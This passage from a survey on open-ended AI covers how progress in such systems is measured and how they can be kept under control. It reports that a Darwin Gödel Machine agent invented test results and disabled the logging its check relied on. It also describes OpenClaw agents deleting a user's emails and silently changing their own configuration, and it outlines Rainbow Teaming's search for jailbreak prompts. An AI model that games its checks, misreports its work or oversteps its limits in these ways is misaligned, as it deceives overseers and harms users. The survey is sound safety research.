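Open-Endedness Bench uses a language model to read and score records, and Shi and colleagues tested how stable the scores are. When the same model scored a record twice, the median difference was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a different model as judge, it was 0.08. Some of the individual scores are less stable. For example, changing the judge moved the evidence score by 0.16 on average in ten chip-design records. In the model-training tasks, two agents typically differed by 0.15 on that score. These figures come from different tasks, but they suggest that small differences between agents on the evidence score mean little unless the same model judged both.

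Stable scores can still be wrong, so it is more useful to compare them with an independent verdict. The 91 model-training runs came from a benchmark with its own published audit of 90 of them, which found 11 that cheated by training on test questions or using a forbidden model. The check in Open-Endedness Bench flagged 10 of these 11. It flagged 23 runs in all, so about half of its flags were on runs that the audit had not identified as cheating. Not all of these flags are mistakes, because the check covers more rules than the audit did, such as the rule against repeating a run and keeping the best result.

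The easiest questions for a machine judge are narrow ones that can be answered with quoted evidence. Shi and colleagues cite a case study in which language models rated an incorrect claim highly when they saw only the agent's written answer. They also cite work in which models struggled to find the decisive error in a long log. Judging whether something is interesting is even harder, and there is no quotation to check the judgment against. In the Picbreeder replication, an archive could score close to the human archive even when it contained many noisy pictures that people could not interpret.

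### A society of language-model agents

*TerraLingua* applies several measures to one system. Twenty language-model agents start on a grid where they must find food. Each lives for at most 100 steps, can have offspring and can leave written notes that outlast it. Agents used the notes to record food locations, propose rules and issue manifestos. The study ran each version of the world five times, for up to 3,000 steps per run.

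A separate language model, called the AI Anthropologist, analysed the logs afterwards. It rated each note's novelty from 0 to 5 relative to all earlier notes and identified which of them had influenced it. These links give each note a lineage, whose depth is the length of its longest chain of ancestors. Each note's complexity was calculated with a formula that combines rare words, resistance to compression, unpredictability and sentence structure.

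| Version | Average length of run | Notes rated highly novel | Deepest lineage | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 steps | 0.21% | 175 | 0.68 |
| Plentiful food and longer memory | 419 steps | 1.06% | 102 | 0.63 |
| Agents cannot read notes | 2,251 steps | 0.12% | 51 | 0.60 |

The ranking of the conditions depends on the measure. Plentiful food gave the highest share of novel notes, and populations that could not read notes survived longest. Agents told to be creative wrote the most complex notes, with a score of 0.73, but neglected to eat and died out after 108 steps on average. Longer memory without extra food produced the deepest lineages, with a depth of 200.

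To measure progress, the paper requires novelty, persistence, deep lineages and complexity together, and it judges the standard version best by this combined test. Combining the measures is sensible, since random text can be novel without leading to anything further, but the paper gives no rule for weighing them against each other. The standard version scores highest on lineage depth only when each run's depths are divided by that run's maximum.

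The novelty figures also depend on the length of the run. "Hello, I'm alive!" received the top score of 5 because it was one of the first notes and there was nothing to compare it with. Ten highly novel notes make up 1% of a run of 1,000 notes but only 0.2% of a run of 5,000. Short runs therefore tend to look more inventive when novelty is measured as a percentage.

Lineages still reached a depth of 51 in the version where agents could not read notes and could learn of earlier ones only through memory or messages. This version is a valuable control because it shows that some of the depth in the other versions would have appeared without any reading. *TerraLingua* mentions a comparison between the AI Anthropologist and human assessments but does not report how well they agreed.

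### Traps that affect every measure

A finite run cannot distinguish a plateau from slow progress. Suppose a system makes ten discoveries between steps 1,000 and 2,000, ten between 2,000 and 4,000, and ten between 4,000 and 8,000, and continues this pattern indefinitely. It makes only about two discoveries in the last 1,000 of those steps, and a system that is about to stop for good could look the same. A long gap does limit the likely rate of discovery. If discoveries occur at random with a constant average rate and none appears in 10,000 steps, that rate is probably below one in 3,300 steps. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) notes that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity, so a rising curve is a reason to run the system for longer before drawing a conclusion.

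More computation raises almost any count of new things, so a fair comparison holds either the computation or the result fixed. Wang and colleagues held the result fixed and found that a stricter rule for transferring agents between courses let POET reach equally varied and difficult courses with about 20% less computation. Stooke and colleagues kept training their fourth generation of agents for as long as the fifth. The fifth still did better, so extra training time does not explain its advantage.

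A score means little without a control that removes the supposed cause of progress. The shadow model in Ecolab and the unreadable notes in *TerraLingua* are such controls. In the chip experiments, a success rate of 29% might on its own have looked like modest skill at recognising improvements, but it was no better than the rate for experiments with no verdict.

Finally, a measure can fail once a system trains on it, as when language models earned a bonus for unusual wording by switching languages. *TerraLingua* avoids this by keeping its observer outside the simulation, where agents cannot learn what it rewards. Shi and colleagues designed defences against an agent that knows their scoring rules, but the runs they scored came from agents that did not know the rules. They see training an agent on the scores as the natural next test. Scoring a typical run takes 652 calls to the judge, which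 makes the method expensive to use as a training reward.

### A checklist for claims of open-endedness

1. What counts as one new thing, and did the researchers decide this before they saw the results?
2. How does a version with random choices, or without selection, score on the same measure?
3. Did the systems under comparison use the same total computation, including failed attempts?
4. Was the curve still rising when the run ended, and how long had the system gone without producing anything new?
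5. Do measures of novelty, quality and reuse agree, or does the claim depend on one of them?
6. Did the system train on the measure, or on a judge much like it?
7. Did people examine a random sample of the output as well as the best examples?
8. Can a reader trace each claimed discovery to a test that the system actually ran, with enough repetitions to rule out luck?

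## Controlling systems whose results cannot be foreseen

Measures of progress describe what an open-ended system has already produced, but controlling the system means preventing harmful results that nobody has seen yet. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, describe a fundamental tension between creativity and control. A search is creative because it finds things its designers did not anticipate, and these can include dangers that they could not have written rules against.

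Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies that want to develop a new technology. One supports research on every subject and shares all its findings, so it is likely to make more discoveries, including better weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists study and what they may share, which avoids some dangers but probably slows progress. They do not claim to know the best arrangement between these extremes.

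### Control through incentives

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer usually tries to describe what they want directly in the reward. In open-ended search, the designer sets up incentives and hopes they will lead to something useful, a role Ecoffet and colleagues compare to that of an economic regulator. The agents that emerge may also have goals that match neither the designer's aim nor the incentives.

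Ecoffet and colleagues use biological evolution as an example, treating it as if its purpose had been to create intelligence. The incentive was to survive and reproduce, yet evolution produced people, who use birth control and care about justice and art. They conclude that it may even be desirable for agents to outgrow the incentives that shaped them. The example is weak evidence that such agents would be safe, because it is a single case. People also judge the outcome by their own values, while a designer who had wanted only reproduction would regard birth control as a failure of control.

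Human attempts to steer evolution have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia damaged ecosystems without solving the problem they were meant to solve. The fox breeders could examine each generation before choosing the parents of the next, but nobody could undo the release of the toads.

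### Where harm could come from

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) argues that unpredictability is part of the definition of open-endedness. But an unpredictable artefact need not be dangerous. For example, nobody could foresee POET's obstacle courses, but they could not affect anything outside the simulator.

Exploration is more likely to cause harm in the real world than in simulation, where a robot that tries something new and falls can start again. A physical robot that falls may break or injure someone. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many near-term risks to arise when agents trained in simulation encounter real conditions that were simulated incorrectly.

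People may also be unable to understand what a system has made. If a search invents a new kind of learning machine, existing methods for explaining neural networks may not work on it. The brain also came from an open-ended search, evolution, and neuroscientists still have not worked out how it works.

The model that judges what is interesting can drift away from human values, and Sheth and colleagues warn that human values may drift as well. People who see many machine-made artefacts may come to accept the system's standards. Updating the model with new human ratings, as OMNI suggests, would then reinforce the drift.

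Agents that are harmless on their own can cause harm together. Hughes and colleagues give the example of flash crashes, in which feedback loops make market prices collapse within minutes. They add that two open-ended systems might interact in a way that stops both from producing anything new.

Sheth and colleagues describe two reported incidents with agents running on a system called OpenClaw. In one, the software compressed the agent's memory and lost an instruction to ask before acting. The agent began deleting the user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. In the other, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to the agent's configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. These incidents show the risks of long-running agents that can change themselves, but neither resulted from a search for novelty.

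Sheth and colleagues also try to define how a safety assessment becomes out of date. If $h(A_{t'})$ is the harm from a future artefact and $M_t$ is what an observer has learned by time $t$, the estimated risk is

$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t].$$

The proposed condition for failure is that one artefact's estimated risk is below a threshold and a later artefact's is above it. Both estimates use only what the observer knows at time $t$, so the condition covers only dangers that the observer can already foresee. For example, if the threshold is 0.01, an observer who estimates the risk of next year's artefacts at 0.05 already knows about the danger. The formula misses the more serious case in which the observer estimates the risk at 0.001 but the true risk is above the threshold.

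### An agent that defeated its check

Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in their main experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite their own code. A separate experiment produced a clear case of score gaming. The language model behind the agents sometimes wrote a command and a made-up result instead of running the command. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any.

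The researchers used the system to look for a remedy. Each agent attempted three programming tasks, and on each it could earn one point for not inventing results and another for using its tools every time. Over 150 rounds, one agent legitimately reached an average of 1.67, after its lineage had developed ways to detect and remove invented results. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it still had the original fault. It had disabled the records that the check depended on, despite an instruction to leave them alone.

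The selection rule favours such an agent. If an agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, a score of 2.0 makes it 20% more likely to be chosen than a score of 1.67. The agent need not intend to deceive, because the search keeps whatever scores well.

Gaming occurred in this run although the agents could not see the code that checked them. Zhang and colleagues report that it was more frequent when agents could see this code, but do not say by how much. Hiding a check therefore seems to reduce gaming.

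Evolutionary searches exploited loopholes in their tests long before language models existed. In the 1990s, Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for speed, and some evolved tall, stiff bodies that moved fast by falling over. Robert Feldt's search for programs to brake landing aircraft produced one that applied an enormous force, which overflowed the simulator's number format and registered as zero. The program got a perfect score, although the force would have wrecked a real aircraft.

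### Safeguards in use and on paper

| Safeguard | Status for open-ended systems |
|---|---|
| Sandboxes, time limits and stored lineages | In use |
| Diversity search for faults in other systems | Tried on a football agent and on language models |
| Self-improvement aimed at a safety problem | One preliminary experiment, with the mixed result above |
| Limits on novelty or complexity | Proposed |
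| Keeping artefacts learnable for people | Proposed |
| Overseers that evolve alongside the system | Proposed |

Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect. They imposed strict time limits, allowed the agents to change only their own code, and did not use them in real projects. These precautions limited damage outside the sandbox but did not prevent the score gaming inside it. The stored lineage makes it possible to trace the perfect score to a particular edit.

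The *Hyperagents* experiments also used sandboxes, human oversight and a fixed evaluation. A fixed evaluation can still fail if it relies on evidence that the agent controls. In the gaming case, the agent's own code produced the records, so generating them outside the code the agent can edit would be safer. Zhang and colleagues suggest including a component that can stop the rest of the system and that the agent cannot modify, but they did not build one.

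A lineage describes only one run. Sheth and colleagues note that small differences can grow until two runs have little in common, which makes it hard to identify the cause of a result. Ecoffet and colleagues propose measuring this by stopping a search partway, making several copies and continuing each with different random choices. If most copies developed the same fault, its cause would probably lie in their shared history or incentives.

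### Limits on exploration

Sheth and colleagues propose keeping the search close to behaviour already known to be safe, or limiting how much each artefact can differ from the last. Neither limit removes the tension between open-endedness and control. If each artefact can differ from the last by at most 0.1 units, a hundred steps can still take the system 10 units from the start. Limiting the step size gives people more time to react, but it does not stop the system from reaching a dangerous region.

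Limiting how far new behaviours can be from a fixed set of safe ones prevents gradual drift into unsafe behaviour, provided that everything within that distance is safe. However, the search will eventually run out of interesting behaviours to find. If the designer adds each approved behaviour to the safe set, the search can continue, but gradual drift becomes possible again.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest two benchmarks. In one, MAP-Elites would have to find good solutions for some cells of its archive without finding good ones for a list of forbidden cells. In the other, novelty search would have to find as many new robot controllers as possible without testing one that hits a wall. This is difficult because the search must predict whether a controller will crash before testing it. A predictor that catches 99% of crashes would still let through ten of every 1,000 crashing controllers. Ten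 crashes would be acceptable in a simulator but perhaps not on a road.

Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must worsen the third. They do not prove this, and it cannot hold for every system. For example, developers could improve a badly designed system on all three by fixing a fault that wasted computation and let unsafe artefacts through. The trade-off is plausible for a well-designed system, since careful review takes time.

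### Keeping people able to follow

Hughes and colleagues treat it as a minimum requirement that artefacts stay learnable for people, because people cannot supervise a system whose results they do not understand. One approach is to use AI to explain the artefacts, though that AI would have to keep up with every new subject. Another is to build systems whose purpose includes teaching people.

Learnability does not guarantee safety, however, because people can also learn to predict a harmful system. Understanding may also come too late. A Go player can safely wait until after the game to study a surprising move, but by the time people understand why a robot did something dangerous, it may already have injured someone.

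People also need a way to act on what they understand. Hughes and colleagues say that a good system would alert its users to unexpected and important artefacts rather than leave users to find them. They consider it an unsolved problem to steer a system towards any goal while keeping it open-ended. Steering matters for usefulness as well as safety, since an undirected system could end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins.

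### Searching for faults in other systems

Because searches tend to find weaknesses in a test, they can also be used to find weaknesses in another system. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) examined TiZero, a program that had learned simulated football over 45 days of training. Their method, MADRID, used MAP-Elites to find starting positions in which TiZero played badly. The archive divided the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball and kept a separate grid for each of 51 comparison players (48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in players).

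MADRID scored each position by regret, the comparison player's result against TiZero minus TiZero's result against itself. On random positions the average regret was slightly negative, so TiZero was the stronger player. But in about 90% of the positions MADRID found, a nominally weaker player did better than TiZero. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot from poor angles and sometimes scored own goals.

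Each estimate came from only four repetitions, and the archive kept the highest estimates, so some of the measured advantage may be luck. But the mistakes are easy to recognise in the recordings. The researchers left retraining TiZero on these positions to future work.

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied the same idea to language models and retrained one. They searched for varied prompts that led a model to give unsafe answers. Variety is important because a search for the highest harm score can keep returning to one kind of attack, as *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed a filter against near-copies, the prompts' success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but they became much more alike.

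They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model to refuse 1,200 of the prompts and tested it on 300 others.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success on held-out prompts | 92% | 0.3% |
| Attack success in a new search | 92% | 39% |
| School-level mathematics | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| General knowledge | 41.2% | 40.5% |

The held-out prompts came from searches against the original model, so the 0.3% mainly shows that the model had learned to resist attacks of that kind. The new search could adapt to the retrained model, so 39% is the better measure of its remaining weaknesses. That figure is still a large improvement, and the model lost little general ability. Samvelyan reports that Meta used the method to test and improve its Llama 3 models.

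The measured success rate depends on the judge in this use too. In a related test on cybersecurity, an automated judge counted every prompt as a successful attack, while human experts put the success rate at 80% to 94%, depending on the model.

### Whether safety work must come first

Sheth and colleagues want funders to support research on these risks, policymakers to require audits, and companies to test their safeguards before deployment. In their main statement, they say that the risks must be addressed "before further development", but in reply to critics they say they do not want to constrain development broadly. The second position is easier to defend, because researchers need some open-ended systems to experiment on.

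Hughes and colleagues argue that research on open-endedness and research on safety should proceed together, since the right safeguards may depend on how a system is built. They also think that open-endedness can make AI safer. Societies keep inventing new laws and institutions as people become more capable, and on this view they will need equally inventive methods to manage advanced AI. If new dangers are inevitable, a fixed set of safeguards will eventually fail, and a system that learns from each failure may do better, provided the early failures are small enough to recover from.

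The fault-finding experiments support part of this view, because searching for variety exposed weaknesses that ordinary training had left. But TiZero and the language model did not change during the search. An open-ended system would keep changing, so a test of today's version might reveal little about next month's. Sheth and colleagues therefore call for tests that continue for as long as the system runs, and for overseers that evolve with it. Such an overseer would need its own measure of success, and the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment shows how a search can game such a measure.
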